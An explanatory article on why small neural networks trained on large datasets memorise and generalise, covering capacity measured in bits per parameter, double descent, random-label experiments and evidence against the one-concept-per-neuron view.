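# Overfitting in small networks on large datasets: why one concept per neuron does not explain memorisation and generalisation

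## What do overfitting, memorisation and "few parameters" mean?

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers. During training, the network produces an output for each example, a formula scores the error, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to reduce it. Overfitting means doing well on the training examples at the expense of new ones from the same source. Real networks only loosely follow the rule, long taught in textbooks, that a network with many adjustable numbers and few examples has room to memorise the examples, while a small network with many examples has to find a pattern. Some networks memorise many more examples than they have neurons and still do well on new ones, which is hard to reconcile with the popular idea that each neuron stands for one thing.

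### One small network

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) trained a network small enough that its parameters can be counted by hand. The network takes the three coordinates of a point in space and should output a single number, the point's height above or below a hilly surface that Freeborn defined with a formula. It has two hidden layers of 24 neurons each.

A neuron is one unit of a layer, with one activation value for each input. To compute that value, the network multiplies every number arriving from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number called a bias, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. For a neuron in the first hidden layer this comes to

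a = max(0, w₁x + w₂y + w₃z + b).

The weights and biases are the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The first hidden layer has 24 × 3 weights and 24 biases, or 96 parameters. The second has 24 × 24 + 24 = 600, and the output layer has 25, for a total of 721. (Freeborn gives 697, 24 fewer.) The hidden width, m, is the number of values each hidden layer passes on, here 24.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. It might be "close to the central peak" in this network or "is in French" in a language model. Under this definition, a feature can be represented by a single neuron or by a pattern across several.

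The loss is the network's error score. Freeborn used the squared difference between the network's output and the true height, averaged over 262,144 training points on a regular grid. The training loss is the loss on the points used for training, and the test loss is the loss on fresh points from the same source. A low training loss with a much higher test loss is the usual sign of overfitting. Freeborn's network had 364 training points for every parameter, too many to store individually, and it approximated the surface well on a finer grid made up mostly of points that were not in the training set.

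### Memorisation, generalisation and a simple sum

Generalisation means doing well on new data by using what is true of the process that produced the training data. Memorisation means storing information about particular training examples rather than about that process. The extreme case of memorisation is a lookup table, which grows with each added example, whereas a rule stays the same size however many examples fit it.

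A network can memorise without overfitting, because memorisation is about what it stores, while overfitting depends on how well it performs on new data. Suppose a network stores a thousand unusual cases and handles everything else by rule. It has overfitted only if storing those cases makes its answers on new data worse.

A correct answer on its own settles little. Suppose the training data contain the line "2 + 3 = 5", and the trained network completes "2 + 3 =" with 5. It may have stored the line, or it may have learned to add. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, make the point with addition and also with 2¹⁰⁰, whose 31 digits look like something a machine could only have learned by rote, although arithmetic produces them. They therefore measure memorisation by compression. For a training example x they define

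unintended memorisation of x = H(x | θ) − H(x | θ, θ̂),

where H is the length in bits of the shortest description of x, θ is a reference model that stands for the general process behind the data, and θ̂ is the trained network. The formula gives the number of bits the trained network saves beyond what general knowledge saves already. Anyone who can add needs almost no bits to write down the answer to 2 + 3, so there is nothing left for memory to save. A random seven-digit telephone number takes about 23 bits, and a network that recites it has saved all of them.

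Prose raises the same difficulty. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes an experiment on a language model with about a billion parameters. The researchers collected 1,000 passages that the model could complete word for word and replaced every exact copy in the training data, to see whether a model trained without them could still complete them. This repeated work by Liu and colleagues, who had found that language models sometimes complete texts word for word without having seen them in that exact form. Stock phrasing or a near-copy elsewhere in the data might be enough for a model to do this.

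### Few neurons, few parameters, few bits

Calling a network small for its dataset may mean that it has few parameters relative to the number of training examples, few neurons relative to the number of concepts or examples it must handle, or too little capacity, in bits, for the information in the data. A network can be small in one of these senses but not in another.

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) describes a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. There are about 98 photographs per hidden neuron. But each of these neurons has a weight for each of 2,352 input values, so the network has 1,209,866 parameters, or about 24 per photograph. Specifying one of ten classes takes about 3.3 bits, so even labels without any pattern take about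 166,000 bits for the whole set. That is only one bit for every seven parameters, so the number of bits is not a constraint either.

Freeborn's network has few neurons and only 721 parameters. Whether those parameters hold too few bits depends on the data. Storing the 262,144 target heights at 32 bits each would take 8.4 million bits, while the parameters take about 23,000 at the same precision. But the heights all follow from a two-line formula, and a network that approximates the formula does not need to store each height. If Freeborn had drawn the heights at random, the network would have had far too few parameters to fit them.

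A parameter count can also understate what a model can fit. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives a textbook example, the family of curves sin(αx), which has a single parameter α. For suitably placed points, every pattern of positive and negative labels has a value of α that produces it, however many points there are. The digits of α encode the labels, so a thousand labels need a number with roughly a thousand digits. On a real computer, a parameter has only 16 or 32 bits, so it can encode few labels this way. Capacity, the most information about a dataset that a network can store, is therefore better measured in bits than in parameters. Morris and colleagues estimate it at about 3.6 bits per parameter for one family of language models.

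### The classical expectation and the random labels

A small model should generalise because it is chosen from a limited number of possible models. Suppose an algorithm picks, from 2ᵇ possible models, the one that scores best on n training examples. A single useless model is very unlikely to score well on a large sample by luck, but the best of a huge number of useless models may well do so. The more models there are to choose from, the more examples it takes to rule out luck. By the standard calculation, the gap between training error and error on new data is, with high probability, at most on the order of √(b/n). A more general result in statistical learning theory replaces b with a measure of how flexibly the models can fit arbitrary labels.

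This is why the classical expectation was that a model too small to fit arbitrary labels must generalise. Here, "generalise" means only that the gap between performance on old and new data is small. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, a model with a small gap can still underfit, doing badly on both. The theorem offers no guarantee for a highly flexible model, but that doesn't imply the model will do badly on new data. Many practitioners still took the absence of a guarantee as a warning.

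In 2016 Zhang and colleagues tested this warning by replacing every label in ordinary image datasets with a random one, so that networks could fit the labels only by memorising them. They then trained standard networks without changing the training settings. A small version of Inception, an image network with 1.6 million parameters, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.8% on test images, which is about chance for ten classes. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training, but got between 86% and 89% of the test images right. The 512-neuron network fitted 99.3% of the random labels. When trained on the true labels, it got about half of the test images right, which is five times chance. On ImageNet, with nearly 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

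So these networks had ample capacity to memorise their training sets, and the smallness argument cannot explain why they did well on real data. Regularisation, the usual name for devices that discourage complicated solutions, did not explain it either. Zhang and colleagues switched such devices off and test accuracy fell only modestly on CIFAR-10. (On ImageNet the drop was a sizeable 18 percentage points, to 59.8%, though chance there is 0.1%.)

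Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every training example, and test error rose gradually with the share of random labels. The same networks had learned the pattern that remained and memorised the exceptions.

The same paper includes a proof that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples with d input values each. The construction projects the examples onto a line and gives each one its own neuron, with the biases staggered so that the first example activates one neuron, the second activates two, and so on. One can then solve for the output weights one at a time. This construction uses as many neurons as examples, whereas the trained network fit 50,000 random labels with 512 neurons.

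Researchers still disagree about why training finds solutions that generalise when so many others would fit the data equally well. The most common answer is that training favours simple solutions among those that fit. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem links the proposed kinds of simplicity to success on new data, whereas the older theory provided such a link for small classes of models.

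### Double descent

The interpolation threshold is the point at which a model can only just fit its training data with zero, or nearly zero, error. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, measured test error on both sides of it. As the model grew, test error first fell and then rose towards the threshold, which is the textbook pattern. Past the threshold it fell again, often below its earlier minimum. They named this curve double descent. In one experiment, they trained a network with a single hidden layer on 4,000 images of handwritten digits. The threshold came at about 40,000 parameters, the number of images times the number of classes, which that network reaches with only about 50 hidden neurons.

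The usual explanation for the peak is that at the threshold there is effectively only one way to fit the data. If a few labels are wrong, fitting them makes the model's predictions worse on other inputs. A larger model can fit the same data in many ways, and training tends to find a smoother one. *Memorizing without overfitting* (Rocks and Mehta, 2020) works this out exactly for two simplified models. In both, test error rises sharply where the number of fitted parameters equals the number of training points.

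Double descent can also occur when the model stays fixed and the dataset grows. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches close to zero training error. As the dataset grows towards this threshold, the network can still fit all the examples, but test error may rise. Past the threshold, the network can no longer fit everything, and test error falls again. In a German-to-English translation task, for example, some networks did worse with 18,000 training samples than with 4,000. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) derives the same effect for a far simpler model, and *Unveiling Multiple Descents in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (2024) reports it in some networks that learn to reconstruct their own input.

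The peak does not always appear. Nakkiran and colleagues found it strongest when some training labels were wrong, and without such noise it often flattened into a plateau. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), studies of how language models improve with size generally do not show it, perhaps because common practices such as stopping training early suppress it. Models other than neural networks, such as linear models and random forests, also show the peak, according to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), which traces it back to some three decades before Belkin and colleagues.

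### Too much text to store

Large language models have far more training data relative to their size than the image networks of 2016. Morris and colleagues cite a version of Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. That is nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. The dimensions in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) imply that the model has about 459,000 neurons in its feed-forward layers, which are built like those of Freeborn's network. That is one neuron for every 33 million tokens. The model's parameters take up around 32 gigabytes. Even if they stored only training text, there would be one bit for every 59 tokens.

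Models of this kind nevertheless repeat some of their training text exactly. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the common test, which gives a model 50 tokens from a training document and checks whether it produces the next 50. A good command of English is not enough to work out how a page of a novel continues, so success here is much better evidence of memory than a correct answer to a sum. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) applied such tests to 14 models and 200 books. Results varied widely by book and by model, but the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and 3.1 appeared to have memorised most of several books, and a few from beginning to end. Word-for-word recall is still very rare compared with everything else such models do, as Freeborn notes,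 and most of what they do well depends on general patterns. The models have far too little capacity to store all their training data, but they store parts of it exactly, in the same neurons and parameters that process new sentences.

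## How much can a network memorise, measured in bits?

The simplest network with an exact answer is the perceptron, a single neuron that outputs +1 if the weighted sum of its N inputs is positive and −1 if it is not. Suppose it has to reproduce the labels of P random inputs, each labelled +1 or −1 by a coin toss. For small P some choice of weights will always work, and for very large P almost certainly none will. Cover showed in 1965 that for large N the changeover comes at P = 2N, and Gardner found the same limit by a different method in 1988, as *Storage of correlated patterns in a perceptron* recounts. Each label carries one bit, so a perceptron can store up to two bits per weight, and one with 1,000 inputs can store about 2,000 labels.

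### Two labels per weight

Cover's proof counts the labellings that a perceptron can produce. With N = 2, the two weights define an arrow in the plane, and the outputs depend only on the arrow's direction. Each training input defines a line through the origin that separates the directions that label it +1 from those that label it −1. P inputs give P lines, which cut the plane into 2P wedges. Every direction within a wedge produces the same labels, and crossing a line changes one of them. The perceptron can therefore produce 2P of the 2ᴾ possible labellings. With four inputs, twice the number of weights, it can produce 8 of 16, or exactly half.

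With more weights, the lines become planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents. A new input adds one boundary, which splits every region it passes through. The number of regions it splits equals the number of pieces into which the old boundaries cut the new one, and the new boundary has one dimension fewer than the whole space. If C(P, N) is the number of labellings, it follows that

C(P + 1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N − 1).

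Solving this and dividing by 2ᴾ gives the share of all labellings that the perceptron can produce. In the form given in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025), it is

C(P, N) / 2ᴾ = 2^(1−P) × Σ (P−1 choose k), summed over k = 0, 1, …, N−1.

The probability that a perceptron with N weights can fit random labels on P inputs equals the probability of getting fewer than N heads in P − 1 tosses of a fair coin. It is 1 when P is no larger than N and exactly one half when P = 2N. For large N, it falls steeply around P = 2N. A perceptron with 100 weights can almost certainly fit 150 random labels, but its chance of fitting 250 is below one in a thousand. The proof requires only that the inputs be in general position, meaning that no N or fewer of them are linearly dependent.

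Gardner instead calculated what share of all possible weight settings reproduces a given set of labels. Each added example rules out some settings. Below the limit, the remaining share shrinks exponentially with N, and above it the share shrinks faster, as *Pseudo quantum advantages in perceptron storage capacity* (2025) explains. The method also extends to inputs that resemble one another, for which the capacity is higher but still proportional to N, according to *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024). The settings that reproduce the labels form a convex region, one without dents or holes, and *The space of interactions in neural networks* (1989) describes this as a rather simple case in which good algorithms can reach the limit.

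The capacity in these proofs is finite even though the weights may have any number of digits, whereas a one-parameter sine curve has infinite capacity. How much a parameter can store depends on how the network uses it, so we can't assume that the perceptron's figure of two bits per parameter also applies to deeper networks.

### From probabilities to bits

Most language models today are transformers, which alternate feed-forward layers with attention layers that carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Theorists have derived bounds for some simplified transformers, but they have no exact figure like Cover's for the networks in use, so Morris and colleagues measured capacity instead.

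The bits a trained network saves in describing an example, beyond those the reference model saves, count as unintended memorisation, and the rest count as generalisation. The shortest possible description of a text can't be computed, so the measurement instead uses the length of a code built from the network's own predictions. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and arithmetic coding turns a text with probability p into about −log₂ p bits. A token that the model predicted with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one it predicted with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Where the definition calls for a description that uses both the reference model and the trained network, the measurement uses whichever gives the text the higher probability. A network that predicts an example worse than the reference model therefore counts as having memorised none of it, rather than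 a negative amount.

For ordinary text, the result depends on the choice of reference model. Morris and colleagues avoided this by training on random sequences, drawing each token independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048. Since 2,048 is 2¹¹, a token takes 11 bits to encode and a sequence of 64 tokens takes 704. These sequences contain no pattern to generalise from, so a trained network can only shorten the encoding by memorising. If it gives every correct token in a sequence a probability of one half, the sequence takes 64 bits to encode, and the network has memorised the other 640. As the training set grows, the total memorised across all sequences eventually stops increasing, and its highest value is the network's capacity.

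The networks followed the design of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They had one to eight layers and between about 100,000 and 20 million parameters. Morris and colleagues trained each network for a million steps, with 2,048 sequences per step, and repeated each run with five random seeds. The networks memorised small datasets completely. Beyond a certain dataset size, the total amount they memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

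The paper lists capacities for sixteen networks, which stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and 3.83 in 32-bit precision. Doubling the size of every parameter therefore increased storage by only 9%. The largest network, with 6.86 million parameters, held 25.1 million bits in bfloat16, or about 3 megabytes. (A figure caption gives 23.9 megabytes, which does not fit the listed capacities.) Those 25.1 million bits are enough for about 35,700 complete sequences, over four times the number of feed-forward neurons in the network.

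The number of bits stored per parameter varied somewhat with the network's shape. In bfloat16 the sixteen networks ranged from 2.86 to 3.94 bits per parameter, and among those with a single layer the figure fell from 3.93 to 2.88 as the width grew from 32 to 256. Even so, parameter count alone predicted storage well. Morris and colleagues also changed the sequence length or vocabulary size and predicted that a network would store either the whole dataset or 3.64 bits per parameter, whichever was less. The predictions were off by less than 2% on average.

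All these figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the best possible weights. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the measurement independently and tracked the effect of longer training. They trained all the parameters of a 2.2-million-parameter network, which already had some training on Wikipedia text, on random sequences of the same kind. The network stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. The last figure is close to the 3.83 that Morris and colleagues found at the same precision, and storage was still rising by a few per cent with each doubling of training time.

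### When the data exceed capacity

Morris and colleagues then replaced the random sequences with 64-token pieces of web text, after removing duplicates. Memorisation again levelled off near the capacity measured with random data. As the training set grew further, unintended memorisation fell, because the networks replaced details of particular examples with patterns that also helped on new text.

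Test loss followed the double-descent curve that Nakkiran and colleagues had found for growing datasets. It rose as the training set approached the network's capacity and fell once the data exceeded it. The switch from rising to falling came at roughly 100,000 sequences, depending on the size of the network. The new step was to measure both the dataset and the capacity in bits, which let Morris and colleagues compare the two directly. They computed the information in the dataset from the compression rate of a reference model, and the capacity from the bits-per-parameter figure.

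Large models are normally far beyond this point. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 could store only one bit for every 520 tokens of its training text. The 3.6-bit figure comes from networks of at most 20 million parameters, but even if it is far off for larger models, their training data would still greatly exceed their capacity. This may be another reason why double descent seldom appears in studies of large language models.

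Morris and colleagues also tested word-for-word recall by prompting each network with the first 32 tokens of a sequence. Networks trained on very small datasets always produced the rest. The success rate fell as the training set grew, but settled above zero, at almost exactly the rate for 10,000 sequences that the network had never seen. So once the training set was large enough, the networks were completing guessable text, and having trained on a passage gave them no measurable advantage on average.

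A network trained on more text than it can hold can still memorise individual passages. One such network, with 20 million parameters and trained on English text, most strongly memorised the examples with the rarest words. Seventeen of the twenty most memorised examples contained text in other languages, and the network could reproduce one Japanese sequence from its first token alone. Earlier work reviewed in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) also found that language models memorise a passage more readily the more often it occurs in the training data. An experiment without duplicates therefore can't rule out that a large model has memorised a book that appears many times in its training data.

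Morris and colleagues suggest that generalisation begins at capacity because a network that can no longer store examples one by one has to save space by sharing information between them, and this sharing leads to general rules. This is a conjecture, because they measured losses and bits but did not look inside the networks for shared information. They also report double descent on random sequences, which have nothing in common to share. The fall in test loss there must have another cause, perhaps that an overfilled network makes less confident predictions about sequences it has not seen.

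Experiments with arithmetic complicate the theory further. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on half of all possible problems in division modulo a prime and tested them on the other half. Larger networks often learned the training problems long before they could solve new ones, a delay called grokking. If a network generalises only when it runs out of capacity, every network with enough capacity to memorise the training set should show this delay.

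Song and Ye used random labels to estimate that their networks could store about 0.785 bits per parameter. For the prime 113, storing the 6,328 training answers without using any pattern in them takes about 43,000 bits, so a network should need about 55,000 parameters to memorise them. Slightly smaller networks learned to solve nearly all the problems, both training and unseen. Somewhat larger networks had enough capacity to memorise the training answers but still generalised without delay. Networks memorised before generalising only at still larger sizes.

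Song and Ye argue that generalisation is delayed when a network can memorise the data with less training than it needs to find the rule, and that larger networks memorise faster. They timed memorising and rule-finding separately, using random labels for memorising. The network size at which the two times were equal tracked the size at which delays began, though it was typically about 48% too high. In this task, at least, a network can generalise long before its memory is full. The 2026 version of the Morris paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, is titled *How much can language models memorize?* Its abstract still states that generalisation begins when capacity fills, but no longer describes this as grokking.

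### Two bits of knowledge

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, got a lower figure by counting facts. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each one a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, and turned these into short English biographies. Because they drew the attributes at random, they knew how much information each biography contained. A birth date, for example, had 67,200 possible values, so it took 16 bits. One person's attributes take about 48 bits, and the name takes a few more.

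After training a model, Allen-Zhu and Li calculated the fewest bits it must have stored to predict the facts as accurately as it did. The result was about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of model shapes and sizes. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters could hold the details of nearly four million people. They estimate that 7 billion parameters could store the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined, although this rests on a rough guess at how much knowledge those texts contain.

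Allen-Zhu and Li derived the figure of 2 bits per parameter from the facts themselves, although Morris and colleagues describe it as an estimate by quantisation, which means storing parameters with fewer digits after training. Allen-Zhu and Li used quantisation as an additional test. Cutting each parameter to 8 bits left capacity intact, while cutting it to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

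No experiment has isolated why the two figures differ, but the methods differ in at least two relevant ways. First, Morris and colleagues count savings on every token, and every token in a random sequence carries 11 bits. Most words in a biography belong to standard phrases and add nothing to the count, but the model still has to learn them. It also has to learn which facts belong to which name, however the sentences are worded and ordered. Second, the model has to be able to use the facts, not just recite the text. Allen-Zhu and Li report that, with further training, models could answer questions about the facts.

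The number of exposures also differs. The 2-bit figure requires the model to see each fact about 1,000 times, and with 100 exposures it falls to 1 bit. Morris and colleagues trained each network on about two billion sequences, counting repeats. If the dataset was just large enough to fill the largest network listed, each sequence appeared more than 50,000 times.

Other text in the training data can lower the figure much further. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with seven times as much irrelevant text, and the model saw each useful fact 100 times, it stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the irrelevant text. When they marked the start of each useful biography with a special token, it stored half as much. Capacity is an upper limit, and how much a network stores of one kind of material also depends on what else it is learning.

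### How far the figure depends on the method

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two estimates into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Some measurements from 2026 fall below this range. Nguyen and colleagues trained transformers on 100,000 random sequences of 100 binary digits each and found that capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters, but at only 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. They counted a sequence only if the network predicted 90% of its digits correctly, which leaves out partial memories. They also showed the network some sequences far more often than others, as happens with words and facts in natural text. At the frequencies they used, the rarest sequence would appear only about 40 times in their longest runs. Capacity depended strongly on repetition in the other experiments, so the low number of repetitions probably explains part of the gap.

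Networks also memorise faster after practice. When Nguyen and colleagues switched to a new set of random sequences halfway through training, accuracy dropped to chance and then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. The largest one-layer network memorised some of the new sequences after one exposure. The number of exposures a network needs is therefore not fixed, even for random sequences.

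Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) dispute the proportional law in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* They argue that earlier researchers tuned their training settings too little and stopped training too soon. They searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn every fact in a set of random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France". When they tuned only the learning rate and the number of examples per step, the required number of parameters outside the embedding table (which holds a list of numbers for each word or name) grew faster than the number of facts. With more thorough tuning and up to 40,000 exposures per fact, the required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, and a width of 19 was enough for 49,920 facts.

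This capacity seems much larger than anyone else had found because it leaves out the embedding table. Every person or place in the data had its own entry in the table, so more facts meant a longer table. For the largest dataset, the table made up 99% of all parameters. With the table included, the networks stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter at the six largest dataset sizes, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

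Another of their experiments supports the same reading. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 and cut the number of names from 9,216 to 96, adding relations to compensate. The required width rose from 6 to 45. By their formulas, the first network has about 56,000 parameters and the second about 34,000, or roughly 2.2 and 1.8 bits per parameter. The rest of the network had to grow because the table was shorter, but bits per parameter changed far less than width did. Basareh and colleagues have shown that careful tuning matters and that width can be a poor guide to capacity, but not that the number of bits grows faster than the total number of parameters. They tested no dataset with more than 49,920 facts.

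Kajitsuka and Sato proved that a transformer needs only about √N parameters to memorise N facts. This does not contradict the measurements, because the proof needs parameters with far more bits than the 16 or 32 that a computer normally provides. N random yes-or-no facts contain N bits, so √N parameters would have to hold about √N bits each. For a million facts, that is 1,000 bits per parameter.

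### Where the bits are

Networks with equal numbers of parameters can store different amounts, depending on where those parameters are. Tan and colleagues tested this with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a network and trained while the network's own weights stay fixed. With about 37,000 parameters, an adapter stored 3.06 bits per parameter when attached to the feed-forward layers and 2.03 when attached to the attention layers. On a half-billion-parameter language model, with shorter training, the figures were 2.27 and 0.53. They suggest that an adapter in a feed-forward layer can change the prediction at a position directly, whereas one in an attention layer can change it only through averages over earlier positions.

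Nguyen and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on one set of sequences and then on another, after which it had forgotten the first set. When they put back the old feed-forward weights and kept the new attention weights, the network again predicted the first set better than chance, without further training. So the feed-forward weights held at least some of the information about particular sequences. But attention layers can also store facts when a model has no feed-forward layers. Allen-Zhu and Li found that such models stored close to 2 bits per parameter with 1,000 exposures per fact.

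Counting the bits a network memorises does not show how they are laid out within a layer. A network holding 25 million bits might store each sequence in a few separate weights or spread it over thousands of weights that also store other sequences. In a perceptron at capacity, all 2N labels depend on the same N weights. Finding out whether larger networks also store their examples in shared weights requires studying individual neurons and the directions in which groups of them respond.

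## What does the one-concept-per-neuron view predict, and where does it fail?

The one-concept-per-neuron view has three versions, and refuting one does not necessarily refute the others. In the most familiar version, each neuron stands for a concept, such as wheels or French text. In the second, which concerns memorisation, each training example has its own neuron, like an entry in a lookup table. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter et al., 2023) describes how this would work in a language model. A neuron activates only for one particular sequence of tokens, and the network then produces that sequence's continuation. The paper calls this scheme extremely inefficient and proposes superposition instead. In the third version, each weight, rather than each neuron, stores one concept or fact.

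The concept version is attractive because it would explain generalisation. A neuron that detects wheels in the training photographs also detects them in new ones, and the network can reuse it for cars, bicycles and prams. It would also let researchers interpret a network one neuron at a time. The lookup table explains memorisation just as simply, and such a network can be built, since the proof by Zhang and colleagues gives each example its own neuron. The concept version is true by construction in the output layer of an image classifier, which has one neuron for each class, so the dispute is about the hidden layers.

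### Local and distributed codes

The dispute began in neuroscience. Around 1969 the cognitive scientist Jerome Lettvin told his students at MIT an invented story about a surgeon who cures a man's obsession with his mother by removing all of the several thousand brain cells that respond to her, then studies grandmother cells. "Grandmother cell" became a name, usually used jokingly, for a neuron that stands for one person or object. Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed something similar a few years earlier. In 2005 researchers who recorded from epilepsy patients found single neurons that responded to pictures of one celebrity, such as Jennifer Aniston, and to few or none of the other pictures they showed. They concluded that only a few neurons, rather than a single one, respond to each person. Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, also warn against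 reducing a concept to one cell.

In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) described two ways an artificial network can represent entities. In a local representation, each entity has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many entities. Hinton and his colleagues granted that local representations are easier to understand and to build by hand. Touretzky and Hinton, who built a rule-following program out of distributed patterns, also conceded that symbols are easier to manipulate when each has its own unit.

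Hinton and colleagues preferred distributed codes partly because they generalise without an added mechanism. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If chimpanzees and gorillas each have their own unit, only the chimpanzee unit's connections change, and nothing changes for gorillas. If both animals are overlapping patterns over the same units, the change also makes the network more likely to infer that gorillas like onions. If it later learns that gibbons and orangutans don't like onions, the corrections undo the change in the connections of units that all apes share, but leave it in those of units that distinguish chimpanzees. When the items have nothing in common, the same effect is harmful and is called interference.

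A local code can imitate this if activity spreads from each unit to the units for similar concepts, though Hinton and colleagues admit that the two kinds of code are then hard to tell apart. They also argue that in a local code it is hard to find a free unit with the right connections for each new concept. Among a million units, each connected at random to 10,000 others, the chance that at least one connects to all six units in a given set is one in a million. This is a bigger problem for brains than for the feed-forward layers of today's networks, where every neuron receives every value from the previous layer.

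Whether a code is local also depends on which items it is meant to represent. If the pattern for a chimpanzee consists of units for "has fur", "climbs trees" and so on, each unit stands for one property, although none stands for chimpanzees. Defenders of the concept version can therefore switch to finer concepts whenever a coarse one has no neuron of its own, so the concept version is testable only once they specify which concepts they mean.

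### Counting items against neurons

The lookup table is easier to test, because researchers know how many examples they trained on. If each neuron holds one example, a network can't memorise more examples than it has neurons, and any further examples must go unstored or replace old ones. Zhang and colleagues' 512-neuron network fitted 99.3% of its 50,000 random labels. If it had stored one photograph per neuron and guessed the labels of the rest, it would have fitted about 11%.

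Morris and colleagues did not count neurons, but their figures for random sequences allow a sharper comparison. The largest network they list has eight layers of width 256. In the GPT-2 design, each feed-forward layer has four times as many neurons as the width, here 1,024, which makes 8,192 in total. (A network built this way for their vocabulary and sequence length has 6,859,264 parameters, in agreement with the 6.86 million they give.)

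This network is full after about 35,700 random sequences, or 4.4 per neuron. If each neuron had stored one whole sequence, the network would have held 8,192 sequences of 704 bits each. That is 5.8 million bits, less than a quarter of the 25.1 million that Morris and colleagues measured.

Even this understates what a lookup table would have to store. The tokens are independent of one another, so the network has to produce a separate arbitrary token at each position as well as recognise the sequence. At 11 bits per token, it stored the equivalent of 2.28 million arbitrary next tokens, or about 280 for each feed-forward neuron.

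Even if the units of the attention layers, the outputs of the feed-forward layers and the 2,048 output units also count as neurons, the total is about 22,500, well short of the 35,700 sequences. The network may have stored many sequences only in part, but then its 25.1 million bits came from even more sequences, and each neuron had to help store more of them. Nothing special happened when the number of sequences passed the number of neurons. The rule that predicted storage to within 2% on average uses the number of parameters and the size of the dataset in bits, not the number of neurons.

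Random sequences contain no concepts, so this count doesn't test the concept version. The biographies Allen-Zhu and Li invented do, if a person counts as a concept, as in the grandmother example. A GPT-2 model with 12 layers of width 768 has roughly 100 million parameters and 36,864 feed-forward neurons. At the rate they measured, it could store the biographies of about 100 people per neuron, so most of these people can't have a neuron to themselves. Counting alone can't show that broader concepts, such as "birth date" or "is in French", outnumber the neurons, because there is no agreed list of the concepts a language model uses.

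Networks have far more parameters than neurons, so we need a different argument against the version of the view that gives each parameter its own item. Morris and colleagues' network stored only 3.65 bits per parameter, and each random token carried 11 bits, so storing a token took about three parameters. Labels are smaller items, and a perceptron at capacity stores two of them per weight, so there is no fixed rate of one item per parameter.

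The network reuses its parameters across the tokens in the data, although it has enough to give each token three of its own. A weight multiplies one incoming number, so it can't recognise a sequence on its own. Recognising a sequence takes a neuron with many incoming weights, all of which affect the result whenever the neuron is active. The embedding table is the clearest example of sharing. In 35,700 random sequences, each of the 2,048 possible tokens occurs about 1,100 times, and the network uses the same 256 parameters for it every time. *Distributed vs. local representation* describes such sharing as standard in feed-forward networks, where one set of weights represents many associations between inputs and outputs.

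Counting therefore rules out a separate neuron for every item, but some neurons could still hold only one item each. If 1,000 of the 8,192 neurons each held only one sequence, the remaining 7,192 would have to hold 4.8 sequences each on average, instead of 4.4. Counting also can't show whether a network with more neurons than items shares its neurons between items. Researchers have to interfere with the neurons to find out.

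### Removing neurons

If each item has its own neuron, deleting a neuron should erase one item and leave the others intact. If items share neurons, the same deletion should slightly damage many of them. Hinton and colleagues tried this on a network that had learned arbitrary meanings for 20 three-letter words. It had 30 units for letters, 20 in the middle layer and 30 for elements of meaning. The middle layer had exactly enough units to give each word its own, but training produced a code in which each unit served many words and each word used many units.

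The intact network gave the correct meaning 99.9% of the time. Removing one middle unit typically raised the error rate slightly for several words. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors. A lookup table would have lost one word entirely, causing about 500 errors if the tests covered all the words equally. In 83 of the 140 errors, the network produced the exact meaning of a different word.

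Hinton and colleagues also added random noise to the connections of the middle units, which cut accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%, and then retrained the network on all but a few words. Performance on the omitted words improved substantially, although their meanings were unrelated to those of the other words. The retraining had removed noise from weights shared by all the words. If each word had its own unit, retraining on the other words would not have improved performance on the omitted ones.

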